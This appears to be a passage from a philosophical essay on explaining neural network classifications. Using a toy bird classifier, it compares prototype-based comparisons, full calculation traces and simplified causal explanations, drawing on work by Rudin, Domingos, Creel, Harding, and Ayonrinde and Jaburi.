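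A user could easily check whether the two models agree about the case at hand, but Rudin also argues that agreement is not enough, because two models can give the same answers using different features. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both features are correlated with race in the data, so a second model that used race could reproduce most of the predictions. An explanation based on the second model would then be "you are predicted to be arrested because you are black", which would be false of the first model's calculation. Rudin believes that the news organization ProPublica made this kind of mistake about COMPAS, a commercial program used in American bail and parole decisions.

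Explanations can also leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the pixels that mattered most to a classification. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence that the dog is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. Such maps show where the evidence lies but not how the network used it.

Rudin also calls the conflict between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features such as age or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, but interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions. ProtoPNet's results suggest that the loss of accuracy for images can be small, although it is not always zero.

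Rudin's argument is strong against models that imitate other models, but it does not show that every explanation is wrong. A full trace is completely faithful, and a comparison account can be true while leaving things out. All comparison accounts, including ProtoPNet's, leave out the encoder, which is too complicated for anyone to comprehend and is therefore a black box by Rudin's definition. This means ProtoPNet is interpretable by design only from the patches onwards. Rudin may accept this, since she describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones.

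### Comparisons for ordinary networks

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, showed how to get comparisons with training examples from a network already trained in the usual way. Their method records the output of every layer for every training example. When a new input arrives, it finds the 75 training examples with the most similar outputs at each layer and counts, for each possible answer, how many of these neighbours have a different label.

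Suppose the bird network has two layers and the method uses three neighbours at each. At the first layer, the neighbours are two cardinals and a tanager, and at the second, three cardinals. One neighbour has a label other than "cardinal", and five have a label other than "tanager". The method compares these counts with counts from a separate set of photographs, where it counts the neighbours whose labels differ from each photograph's correct label. If 60% of those photographs had at least one such neighbour and 2% had at least five, then "cardinal" gets 0.60 and "tanager" 0.02. The method chooses "cardinal" and reports 0.60 as the answer's credibility, a measure of how well the training data support it.

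This procedure replaces the network's final rule, so the neighbours determine the answer. It changed accuracy on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs by at most 0.3 percentage points. Its credibility score also helped flag inputs unlike anything in training. When Papernot and McDaniel showed the digit classifier pictures of letters, the average credibility was 6%, while the original network gave its answers an average probability of 33%.

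Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours in the looser way that Lipton describes, to investigate a known mistake. A popular image classifier had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football "basketball", and other researchers had suggested racial bias. The ten nearest training images labelled "basketball" showed seven black players and three white ones, often with a ball in the air that looked like the football. Papernot and McDaniel guessed that the ball mattered, and when they cropped it out, the label changed to "racket". The neighbours had played no part in the classifier's decision, but they led to a hypothesis that could be tested. The test was imperfect because cropping also removed some of the background.

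*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) presents SimplEx, a method that describes a new input as a mixture of examples the user chooses, without changing the network's rule. A doctor could choose patients they know. SimplEx searches for weights between 0 and 1, adding up to 1, that bring the weighted average of the examples' coordinates as close as possible to the input's coordinates.

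The red bird at (3, 4) is an exact mixture of the three reference examples:

(8/13) × (3, 3) + (3/13) × (1, 4) + (2/13) × (6, 8) = (3, 4).

The point (3, 4) is therefore about 62% first cardinal, 23% second cardinal and 15% tanager. SimplEx requires a network whose last layer is linear, because the same percentages then apply to the output. Suppose such a layer replaced the nearest-neighbour rule and computed a cardinal score of 12 minus the sum of the two coordinates. The three examples would score 6, 7 and −2. Mixing these scores in the same proportions gives 5, exactly the layer's score for (3, 4).

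When no mixture fits exactly, SimplEx reports the remaining distance. For a photograph at (6, 9), the closest mixture would be the tanager alone, with an error of 1. Several mixtures may also fit equally well. Adding a fourth bird photograph would usually allow many mixtures for the same point, and the choice between them would not change the output. The mixture accurately describes where the input lies, and when it fits exactly, the output follows from it. But the network does not compute the mixture, and it might never have been trained on the doctor's patients.

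### Any trained network as a sum of similarities

A mathematical result seems to show that comparison is much more common than this. Pedro Domingos argued in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) that standard deep networks are approximately equivalent to an older kind of program, which stores its training data and makes predictions by measuring how similar new inputs are to it. The University of Washington's *Uncovering secrets of the black box* (2020) quotes him as concluding that deep networks are more intelligible and less revolutionary than people had thought.

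Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly makes small changes to the weights that reduce the error on the training examples. The gradient for an input lists, for each weight, how much the output would change if that weight increased slightly. If two inputs have similar gradients, a change to the weights that raises the output for one also raises it for the other. Domingos measures this similarity by multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the products.

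Each training example changes the weights, and each change in the weights changes the output for every other input. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ Lᵢ′(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

Here f₀(x) is the output before training and Kₜ(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between the new input and training example i at time t. Lᵢ′(t) is the rate at which the error on that example would rise if its output rose. (When there are many examples, some versions divide the sum by their number.)

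A small example shows why this works. Suppose a network multiplies two features by two weights, both starting at zero, and adds the results. It trains for one step on a cardinal at (2, 1), whose output should be 1, and a tanager at (1, 3), whose output should be −1. With a step size of 0.1 and squared error (halved, so that its rate of change is the output minus the target), the weights become 0.1 × [(2, 1) − (1, 3)] = (0.1, −0.2). For a new bird at (3, 1), the output is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. We can get the same output from the new bird's similarities to the training examples. The gradient of this network's output with respect to its weights is the pair of features, so the new bird's similarity to the cardinal is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and its similarity to the tanager is 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. Multiplying each similarity by the step size and the target gives 0.7 for the cardinal and −0.6 for the tanager,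 which add up to 0.1.

One objection is to the name "kernel machine". In a true kernel machine, each training example has a fixed coefficient, and only the similarities depend on the new input. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) points out that Domingos gets his sum into this form by multiplying and dividing by the total similarity, which makes the coefficients depend on the new input too. Domingos acknowledges this in the seminar slides *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*. The sum is still correct, but it does not give each training example a fixed importance for every decision.

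The formula also assumes that training takes infinitely small steps. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) found in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* that the steps used in practice are large enough to cause significant errors. They derived an exact version for real networks by accounting for each step separately. In general it gives one kernel machine per training step, but for the usual classification error the steps can be combined into a single machine with fixed coefficients. The exact version requires the untrained network to give the same output for every input, which engineers can arrange by setting the last layer's weights to zero. It also calculates the gradient for the same photograph differently depending on whether the photograph is a training example or a new input.

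Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the result to the training methods engineers mostly use, which work on random batches of examples. Their formula gives the average output over the random choices rather than the output of any one trained network, and its error shrinks as the training steps get smaller. Their assumptions exclude rectified linear units, which are very common. They also stress that two inputs can be far apart by ordinary distance and still have similar gradients. A training photograph that contributed heavily to the label "cardinal" may therefore look nothing like the photograph being classified.

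### If nearly every network makes comparisons

If comparing an input with examples were enough to explain a decision, the kernel result would explain the decisions of most modern classifiers, including those that Rudin calls black boxes, and there would be little reason to design networks like ProtoPNet. For the mammogram classifier described earlier, the explanation would be a sum of 41,479 terms, one for each training image. Calculating each term would require the gradients for every weight throughout training. Few radiologists would find this sum more helpful than the full trace.

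Defenders of the view can avoid this conclusion by requiring the comparisons to be steps in the calculation. ProtoPNet meets that requirement, because it computes the distances and would give different scores if they changed. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors meets the requirement when the method itself supplies the label. SimplEx and the kernel sum do not, since a trained network classifies a photograph without comparing it to the training examples. The kernel sum better explains how training produced the output than how the trained network calculated it.

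It is not enough for each comparison to be a real step in the calculation, because a classifier could meet that requirement by comparing every input with 41,479 stored images, using a measure of similarity that nobody understands. Defenders of the view also need the comparisons to be few enough to inspect and to use a kind of similarity that people can recognize. ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes, which is manageable only because a user can concentrate on the few that contributed most to the species it predicts.

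### Reasoning from cases, as experts do

Chen and colleagues defend their kind of explanation by pointing out that experts use it too. A radiologist compares a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours, and an ornithologist might say that a bird's head and wing bars look like those of a clay-colored sparrow. People accept these comparisons as good reasons, although no expert can describe what happens in the visual system when two heads look alike. It would therefore seem unfair to demand more of a network than of an expert.

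The analogy holds only if the person and the network treat the same things as similar. When an ornithologist shows people a picture of a sparrow, they can see the resemblance because their eyes and brains work in much the same way as the ornithologist's. They can also ask which part is similar, and the ornithologist can point to the wing bars. ProtoPNet can mark a region, but it gives only a distance between that region and the example, without identifying which features are similar.

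Chen and colleagues reason that if a patch of a photograph is very close to a prototype in representation space, the photograph must contain a similar concept. As evidence, they report that the patches nearest to a prototype generally showed the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. For a photograph of a cardinal, the three nearest prototypes were all heads of cardinals. These examples are encouraging, but Chen and colleagues chose not to measure interpretability numerically and do not report how often the pattern fails.

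Training doesn't guarantee that it will hold. The digit network had a decoder, so Li and colleagues could argue that two very close points should decode to similar-looking images. ProtoPNet has no decoder, and its training images are labeled only by species, not by bird part. In the earlier example of cardinals photographed in snow, a snowy patch could serve as a good cardinal prototype. Chen and colleagues remove many background prototypes automatically by finding those whose nearest patches come from several species, but this method would keep a prototype of snow that appeared only behind cardinals.

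A box around bare snow would alert the user to the problem, but the problem is harder to notice when the box also contains the bird's head. The user sees two red crests and concludes that the network matched them, while the small distance may be due to the snow. If so, the comparison account would still be faithful, since the network computed that distance and used it, but the user would mispredict how the network would treat a cardinal photographed in summer. People can't always see why the network found two patches alike, so *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a method for explaining ProtoPNet's prototypes.

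## The view that opaque features leave the decision unexplained

If users cannot tell whether a small distance reflects a red crest or a patch of snow, one can argue that nobody has yet explained the decision to them. On this view, a correct list of steps is not enough when people do not know what the steps operate on. The recorded talk *AI3SD Video* (McNeill, 2022) starts from the puzzle behind this view. Leading designers call their own neural networks opaque, even though people know everything that goes on inside them and usually know their training data and design too. The designers must lack some kind of explanation, but it is not obvious which.

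### Two encoders, one set of distances

Suppose two teams have each trained an encoder for the bird classifier. Both encoders put the new photograph at (3, 4) and the three reference examples at the points given earlier.

In one team's encoder, the first coordinate rises with the brightness of red plumage and the second with the darkness of the wings. The tanager, which is scarlet with black wings, therefore has the highest values, (6, 8).

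The other team's encoder responds to bird feeders. The photographs show all three cardinals, including the new one, at feeders, and the tanager in a forest. This encoder starts from (6, 8). It lowers the first coordinate according to how much of the background a feeder fills, and the second according to how sharply the feeder is in focus. For the new photograph, it subtracts 3 and 4, which gives (3, 4).

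Both classifiers find distances of 1, 2 and 5 and answer "cardinal", so their comparison accounts are identical, including the reference photographs that the user sees. Suppose someone then removes the feeder and photographs the same bird in the same pose.

| | Plumage encoder | Feeder encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates with the feeder | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Coordinates without the feeder | (3, 4) | (6, 8) |
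| New distance to the first cardinal | 1 | 5.8 |
| New distance to the second cardinal | 2 | 6.4 |
| New distance to the tanager | 5 | 0 |
| New label | cardinal | tanager |

Without a feeder, the feeder encoder has nothing to subtract, and the cardinal lands exactly on the tanager.

The two classifiers share a comparison account but disagree about the second photograph, so nobody can tell from the account whether the original label depended on the feeder. If an explanation of a decision has to include what mattered about the photograph, the comparison account is not an explanation. A defender can reject that condition and say the account was only meant to explain how a position leads to a label, which it does. But users of the feeder classifier who judged the resemblance from the reference photographs would see three red birds and be misled.

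Creel describes a real case of this kind from Google. Engineers took a network trained to recognize objects, started from random noise, and repeatedly altered the image so that the network rated it as more like a dumbbell. The pictures showed dumbbells with forearms and biceps lifting them. The engineers suspected that the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm. Creel thinks they were unlikely to discover this from the pattern of correct answers alone, since an arm is a good sign of a dumbbell as long as every dumbbell in the data has one.

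### Rotating the representation space

One more photograph, of a cardinal without a feeder, would be enough to tell the two encoders apart. But even someone who knew the distances between all possible photographs could not tell from them what either coordinate measures.

To see why, we can replace the plumage encoder's coordinates (x, y) with (0.6x + 0.8y, −0.8x + 0.6y). This rotates the space by roughly 53 degrees about (0, 0).

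| Photograph | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New photograph | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| First cardinal | (3, 3) | (4.2, −0.6) |
| Second cardinal | (1, 4) | (3.8, 1.6) |
| Tanager | (6, 8) | (10, 0) |

The new photograph is still at distance 1 from the first cardinal, since √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1, and the other two distances are still 2 and 5. A rotation preserves the distance between any two points. If R is the table of numbers that performs the rotation, and Rᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged, then RᵀR leaves every point where it was. For two points a and b, the squared distance after the rotation, (a − b)ᵀRᵀR(a − b), therefore equals the squared distance before it, (a − b)ᵀ(a − b).

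Engineers could build the rotated classifier by changing only the weights of the encoder's last layer. In the earlier trace, this layer received 2, 0 and 5 and used the weights 0.5, 1 and 0.4 for the first coordinate. With the weights 1.1, −1 and 0.56, it would instead compute 2.2 + 0 + 2.8 = 5. If they also changed the second coordinate's weights in the same way and ran the reference examples through the new encoder, the classifier would give every photograph the same label as before, with the same distances, so nobody could detect the change from the distances. But its first coordinate would now measure a mixture of red and dark wings instead of the brightness of the red.

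The two arguments support different conclusions. The feeder example shows that a few distances do not determine what the classifier will do next. The rotation never changes what the classifier does, so a defender of comparison accounts can fairly reply that nobody needs to know what the axes mean in order to explain a decision. For a classifier that uses only distances, it may be better to ask which changes to a photograph move it towards or away from a cardinal than to ask what the 3 measures. This reply does not apply inside most networks, where a unit such as max(0, z) acts on each number separately, so rotating the axes before the unit acts generally changes the output.

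### What the trace adds

The plumage and feeder classifiers have the same comparison account, but their full traces differ because the traces include the two encoders' weights. An engineer with the feeder classifier's trace can run the second photograph through the same weights and get "tanager", a result the comparison account left open.

But, as with the snow, the engineer first has to think of removing the feeder, and nothing in the record marks one group of multiplications as the part that detects feeders. Even if removing it changes the label, the encoder might be responding to feeders, to any vertical object behind a bird, or to the blurred lawns that usually surround feeders, and the engineer would need different photographs to test each possibility. The trace therefore lets the engineer test any guess about what the coordinates measure, but it doesn't provide the guesses.

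### Kinds of opacity

Creel's distinction between three kinds of transparency helps to identify what is missing. Run transparency is knowledge of a program as it ran on one occasion, functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm it follows, and structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. In her view, people can have any one of these without the others.

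A full trace provides most of run transparency, which for Creel also includes knowing the input data and how people collected them. It contributes less to structural transparency. Creel grants that anyone with the weights and an image could follow the responses of thousands of artificial neurons and predict the classification. In this sense, at least for smaller networks, people know how the code realizes the algorithm. But they would not know why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. She concludes that "we lack functional transparency". For the feeder classifier, functional transparency would mean knowing a rule such as "the more feeder, the closer to the cardinals".

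Creel also denies that following one path through a program makes the whole program transparent, because an otherwise impenetrable program might have one very short path, such as one that immediately produces an error message. Similarly, a trace of the calculations for one photograph doesn't make the whole classifier transparent, although the classifier applies the same weights to other photographs.

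*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey 2024) gives a reason to doubt that length is the only obstacle to understanding a classifier's decision from its trace. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map without giving neighbouring regions the same colour. The computer took more than a month to check 1,834 cases, and no mathematician can read it all. Yet Appel and Haken could in principle say at any moment which case the computer was considering and how far it had got, because it was doing what they would have done by hand.

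Suppose mathematicians have trained a neural network to recognize maps for which four colours are enough. It has never made a mistake in testing, and it approves all 1,834 cases in about a minute. The mathematicians can tell which case it is working on, but not how it is evaluating that case. Duede and Davey accept that the network is transparent in the "numerically trivial sense" that its weights can be inspected, but they deny that it has done the mathematicians' reasoning for them, since nobody knows what algorithm it followed. Its calculation may well be shorter than Appel and Haken's, so length alone cannot account for the difference between the two.

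Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, gives more weight to size. He calls a network inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a particular output for a particular input. He calls it training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, the training data led to its parameters. A record of the calculations behind one decision does not reduce training-opacity. Whether it reduces inference-opacity depends on what causes that opacity. To test a possible cause, Søgaard takes a small, easily understood model, such as a short series of if-then rules, adds one property of neural networks to it, and asks whether it has become opaque.

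By this test, a very large number of parameters is enough to make a model opaque, but using quantities with no defined meaning is not. Søgaard argues that a short list of rules would stay clear even if one rule depended on a compound quantity such as mass, the product of volume and density. If a compound of very many inputs is hard to understand, he attributes the difficulty to the number of inputs.

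The example helps Søgaard less than it seems to, because everyone already knows what volume and density are. If someone renames them a and b and hides where they come from, the list of rules is as short as before, but nobody can say what it sorts things by. Søgaard could answer that a network's coordinates are calculated from pixels, whose meaning is known, and that the calculation is obscure only because there is so much of it. That probably explains why a coordinate's meaning is hard to find, but it does not show that having the calculation amounts to having the meaning.

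In 2022, the philosopher of science Boge distinguished two kinds of opacity. Opacity about *how* concerns the complexity of the algorithm, including the way training alters the network in response to data, and large computer simulations have it too. Opacity about *what* concerns what the network has learned. Reducing one need not reduce the other. A full record of a classifier's calculations shows how the trained network reached one output, though not how training shaped the network, so it removes some opacity about *how* but none about *what*.

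Boge compares a trained network with the equation for a damped oscillation, such as that of a mass on a spring. Physicists who use the equation know what each symbol stands for, such as the position of the mass, the friction or the frequency. If they apply the same equation to the concentration of a chemical, they know the symbols' new meanings too. Nobody assigns such meanings to the weights of a deep network, so people can interpret it only through what they take its inputs and outputs to represent. Boge accepts that researchers can associate particular units with edges or colours in an image, but he regards the resulting model of the network as constructed rather than discovered. He is mainly concerned with whether scientists can learn about the world from a network's predictions, which they might fail to do even if they understood its decisions perfectly well. His distinction is still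 useful for the bird example, because a complete account of how the network calculated its answer does not reveal the role of the feeder.

Facchini and Termine's term *semantic opacity* fits the unlabelled coordinates most directly. A full trace reduces semantic opacity only once someone uses it to investigate what the numbers mean. That investigation is largely technical, and Raleigh and Knoks (2025), in *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*, cite Creel, Boge and Søgaard alongside studies that search for features inside networks.

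### When a coordinate represents plumage

Suppose an engineer claims that the first coordinate stands for red plumage. The claim could be false, so we need a way to check it. Computer scientists often call any list of numbers inside a network a representation, and in that sense the claim would be trivial. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding uses the word more strictly, as philosophers of cognitive science do, and proposes three criteria. A pattern of activity inside a system represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding writes about language models but means the criteria to apply to many kinds of network.

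Information is the easiest criterion to meet. Researchers can train a small second classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the network's internal numbers, and then test it on new inputs. If it succeeds, the numbers carry information about the property. The amount is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where Z is the property, h is the internal activity, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows h.

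Suppose half the photographs in a collection show red birds, so the uncertainty about redness is 1 bit, as for a coin toss. Suppose also that the first coordinate responds only to feeders, and that it indicates a feeder in 90% of the photographs of red birds and in 10% of the others. Knowing whether the coordinate indicates a feeder reduces the uncertainty about redness to about 0.47 bits. The coordinate therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about plumage, and a probe for redness would be right for 90% of the photographs, even though plumage has no effect on the encoder's output.

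The criterion also shows why the trace of a single decision is not enough. Harding points out that it makes no sense to ask how much information one set of activations carries by itself, just as one message is informative only relative to a code. If the value 3 indicates red plumage, it does so only because of how the coordinate varies across many photographs.

Harding proposes an intervention to test the second criterion, which is use. Researchers would change the first coordinate so that it gave less information about redness, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the classifier did worse at naming species. This test would also need many photographs. If they changed only the first coordinate of the photograph at (3, 4), the label would stay "cardinal" unless the coordinate rose above 7.

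This test requires researchers to remove the information in whatever form the rest of the network reads it, and they do not know what form that is. Harding says that having all the low-level facts does not solve this problem, because a complete account of the function that the later layers compute is available but reveals very little about how they handle information about higher-level properties. She suggests using probes as stand-ins for the network's own way of reading the activity. An intervention counts only if it makes every successful and plausible probe less certain, and she suggests considering only simple probes.

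The other difficulty is that the same numbers may carry information about several properties. In the feeder classifier, any change that hid the feeder would also hide most of what the coordinate indicates about plumage. The classifier would then do worse, and careless researchers might conclude that it had been using plumage. Researchers would need photographs of red birds away from feeders and other birds at feeders to separate the two.

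Misrepresentation, the third criterion, is meant to help explain failures. If a brown sparrow in sunset light gets a high value on a plumage coordinate, and the classifier then treats it as a red bird, the coordinate has misrepresented the sparrow. The cardinal without a feeder is more instructive. The feeder encoder's coordinates would misrepresent this bird if they represented plumage. If they represent feeders, they are accurate, because no feeder is present, and the fault lies in a classifier that relies on feeders to recognize cardinals. The numbers in the trace are the same on either reading. An engineer who accepted the plumage reading would look for a nonexistent fault in how the encoder detects red.

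Other writers think the third criterion is unnecessary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for determining when a language model has something like beliefs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The same paper objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general and so less useful in explanations. For example, if engineers reused the plumage encoder to guess the season, they would have to establish again that its first coordinate represented plumage.

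The disagreement hardly affects the bird classifier, because showing that the classifier has information about plumage and uses it already requires more than a trace contains. The trace contains the weights researchers need for the intervention, but they must supply the hypothesis about plumage and a large set of photographs labelled for it.

### Features without names

Erasmus and colleagues would say that all of this is interpretation, and that the explanation was complete before anyone labelled the coordinates. Hill's point about human vocabulary strengthens the objection, because people may have no word for what a coordinate corresponds to. It would then be unreasonable to call the decision unexplained because the coordinate has no label.

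Creel's account of the dumbbells gives this objection some support. The engineers treated the arms as a mistake and wrote that the network had failed to grasp the essence of a dumbbell. Creel replies that people make dumbbells to lift them, so a lifting arm could reasonably belong to the concept. People who insist that a network's features match their own may be imposing a standard that the task does not require. She also thinks some opacity is permanent, because the factors that influence a network's classifications often differ in kind from the reasons people give.

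However, the user of the feeder classifier needs to know what the coordinate responds to more than what to call it. Suppose the encoder responded to some combination of background texture and lighting that has no name in any language. Researchers could still find out which changes to a photograph raised the coordinate and which left it unchanged, and illustrate both with pictures. Anyone who had studied the pictures could then make a fair guess about how the classifier would label the next cardinal. The objection is therefore a good reason to stop requiring a human name for the feature, but we still need to know what the coordinate responds to.

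A defender of the trace can also reply that the weights already determine what the coordinate responds to. They do, just as the axioms of geometry determine every theorem, including those nobody has proved. If an explanation can contain facts that nobody has yet worked out from it, the trace explains the label's dependence on the feeder. Erasmus and colleagues can accept this. Their critics will say that an engineer who has the trace but has never suspected that the feeder matters does not yet know why the classifier called the bird a cardinal. The critics seem closer to what people ordinarily mean when they ask why.

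### Opaque people

It may still seem unfair to ask more of a classifier than of a person, as Chen and colleagues suggest in defending ProtoPNet. Søgaard compares networks with a doctor called Mary, whose sleep apnea patients have all, by chance, had bushy eyebrows. A new patient, Eric, has bushy eyebrows and complains of shallow breathing at night, and Mary diagnoses sleep apnea. Eric suspects that his eyebrows influenced her. Mary may sincerely deny it, but people are often wrong about what influenced them, and nobody can print out the calculations in her brain as they could a network's. Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than people.

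Søgaard is probably right about access, but the example also suggests that Eric wants to find out whether his eyebrows made a difference, rather than access for its own sake. He could not learn this from a complete record of Mary's neurons until someone had worked out which activity related to eyebrows. Søgaard accepts that explanations in terms of billions of neurons would not be useful. If human judgments are opaque in the same way, they too are partly unexplained, which does not show that the classifier's decisions are explained.

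People can have good reason to trust a judgment that they cannot explain. Duede and Davey discuss the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. If the genius has a long record of being right, others have good evidence for the next result, even if they do not understand why it is true. An expert birdwatcher's word and a well-tested classifier's label are often good evidence in the same way. But a record of success is good evidence only while conditions stay the same. The feeder classifier could have a perfect record on photographs taken in gardens and still mislabel a cardinal photographed in a forest.

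Mary's hospital could test whether eyebrows affect her diagnoses by giving her notes and photographs of invented patients who differ only in their eyebrows. She would tire or guess the purpose before she had seen many. Engineers can run thousands of such pairs through a classifier in a few minutes, but someone must first think of testing eyebrows.

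## The view that an explanation must be simpler than the calculation

Once engineers know that the feeder matters, they can explain the label in a sentence: the photograph shows a large, sharp feeder, and this classifier puts such photographs near the cardinals. The sentence leaves out almost everything in the trace. Some philosophers and interpretability researchers think this omission makes it a good explanation, and that the trace fails to explain the label because it is too detailed.

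### A proof that explains badly

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the trace the "straightforward explanation" and point out that every network has one for every input. If f is the network, x the photograph and y the label, the trace is a formal proof that f(x) = y, because each line follows from earlier ones by arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi deny only that the trace is typically a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

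They compare unexplained predictions to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that can convince someone of a statement (for example, that the sender knows a password) while revealing nothing else. Although a trace hides nothing, a reader who has checked every line of it may similarly be certain of the label without learning what mattered in the photograph.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to say what mechanistic interpretability, the search for features and mechanisms inside networks, should produce instead. They set four conditions for a valid explanation of this kind:

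- **Model-level:** it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, such as the program that picks words from a language model's list of probabilities.
- **Ontic:** it refers to real things. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails, because there is no aether.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output, without gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** it makes predictions that a test could refute.

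The trace meets all four, as they acknowledge in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025). To say what is wrong with it, they need further standards. They draw these from several schools in the philosophy of science and call them explanatory virtues. The main virtues are below, with a verdict on the trace for each.

| Virtue | Meaning | Does the trace have it? |
|---|---|---|
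| Accuracy | It makes the observed data probable | Yes |
| Precision | It rules out many other possibilities | Yes |
| Consistency | It contains no contradictions | Yes |
| Simplicity | It is short, or needs few entities | No |
| Unification | It ties many observations together | No |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that nobody had when proposing it | No |
| Hard to vary | Small changes make it fit worse or make it more complex | No |
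| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles | No |

Several of these verdicts are too harsh if the trace includes the weights. An engineer can use the weights to calculate the label of a new photograph, which looks like fruitfulness, and the same weights apply to every photograph, which is a kind of unification. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the trace is easy to vary because a small change to one weight would rarely affect the network's performance. But the altered trace would be a false record, and anyone could find the error by comparing it with the network. Only the criticism that the trace is not simple clearly holds.

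Their reason for valuing simplicity does not quite fit this case. They define the virtues as signs that an explanation is true, which helps a scientist choose between rival theories. An engineer with a correct trace already knows that it is true. If simplicity matters here, it must be because it helps people understand, or because an explanation should contain only what made a difference to the decision.

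A short explanation must also be faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define *explanatory faithfulness* as how closely the intermediate values an explanation gives for each layer match the network's own, over a set of inputs. *Behavioural faithfulness* requires only the same outputs. For example, the two-unit network that computes an absolute value as max(0, x) + max(0, −x) could be explained as squaring x and taking the square root. That explanation would predict every output correctly but misdescribe how the network computes it. The trace is perfectly faithful in both senses, so a simpler account can at best equal it in faithfulness.

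### Pegs, pigeons and Rasputin

The complaint about detail is older than modern neural networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what would be left to do if scientists could record and alter every neuron in a brain. They note that many writers have argued that those scientists would still be far from explaining thought. Engineers already have this kind of access to artificial networks.

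One of those writers, the philosopher Hilary Putnam, gave a well-known example in the 1970s. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A rigid cubical peg, slightly less than an inch wide, goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could deduce this from the positions of all the atoms in the peg and the board and the forces between them. A much better explanation is that the peg is narrower than the square hole, but its diagonal, about 1.3 inches, is too long for the round one. This explanation works equally well for wood and steel. Putnam was willing to call the deduction from atoms an explanation, as long as everyone agreed that it was a terrible one. His view is therefore closer to that of Erasmus and colleagues than it first appears, since they accept that complexity can make an explanation worse.

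Moving to a higher level improves an explanation only if the details left out are irrelevant, and someone has to work out which ones are. Putnam could ignore the atoms because they make no difference to which hole a rigid peg fits. The trace resembles his deduction from atoms, and the comparison account resembles his geometry in that it would hold for any encoder that produced the same distances. But the choice of encoder does make a difference, since the plumage and feeder encoders shared a comparison account and then gave different labels to the next photograph.

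James Woodward's theory of causal explanation offers a test. Geiger, Harding and Icard, who adopt a theory of this type, say that explaining something means finding what makes a difference to it, answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and showing how someone could in principle control it. Woodward also asks for causes that are *proportionate* to their effects, a demand that goes back to the philosopher Stephen Yablo. In Yablo's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet color guaranteed the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so the proportionate cause is that the triangle was red.

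Citing 150,000 pixel values as the cause of "cardinal" is the scarlet mistake on a large scale, because many other photographs would have received the same label. For the feeder classifier, "there was a green feeder full of sunflower seeds" would also be too specific if neither the colour nor the seeds mattered. "There was something behind the bird" would be too broad, since a tree would not have had the same effect. A proportionate explanation would cite the feeder's size and sharpness.

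Michael Strevens describes a procedure for reaching such an explanation. It starts with a set of causal facts that together entail the event, then removes each fact, or replaces it with something vaguer, as long as what remains still entails the event. The gravity of Mars had some effect on every particle in Rasputin's body, but the procedure removes this fact because an account of his murder entails his death without it.

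The procedure works well on the last step of the bird classifier. The first cardinal is at (3, 3) and the tanager at (6, 8). By comparing the two squared distances, one can show that a point (x, y) is closer to the cardinal whenever

3x + 5y < 41.

For the photograph at (3, 4), the left side of the inequality is 29, so the explanation can give the inequality instead of the exact coordinates. It can also leave out the second cardinal, because the first is enough to guarantee the label.

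To go back further, we need to know what the encoder does. The feeder encoder starts from (6, 8) and subtracts an amount a for the size of the feeder and an amount b for its sharpness. Putting 6 − a and 8 − b into the inequality turns it into

3a + 5b > 17.

A user of this classifier most needs to know that it will label a photograph "cardinal" if the feeder is large and sharp enough, and that the bird plays no part in the explanation.

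Strevens is stricter than Putnam or Ayonrinde and Jaburi. He holds that details that make no difference do not belong in an explanation, so an untrimmed trace contains an explanation but is not one. However, arithmetic on the coordinates only got us to 3x + 5y < 41. We reached the second inequality because we had been told what a and b measured. An engineer who did not know this could still write down the condition that the pixels must meet, but it might be as long as the encoder. Trimming a trace into something short therefore usually requires finding out what the features are.

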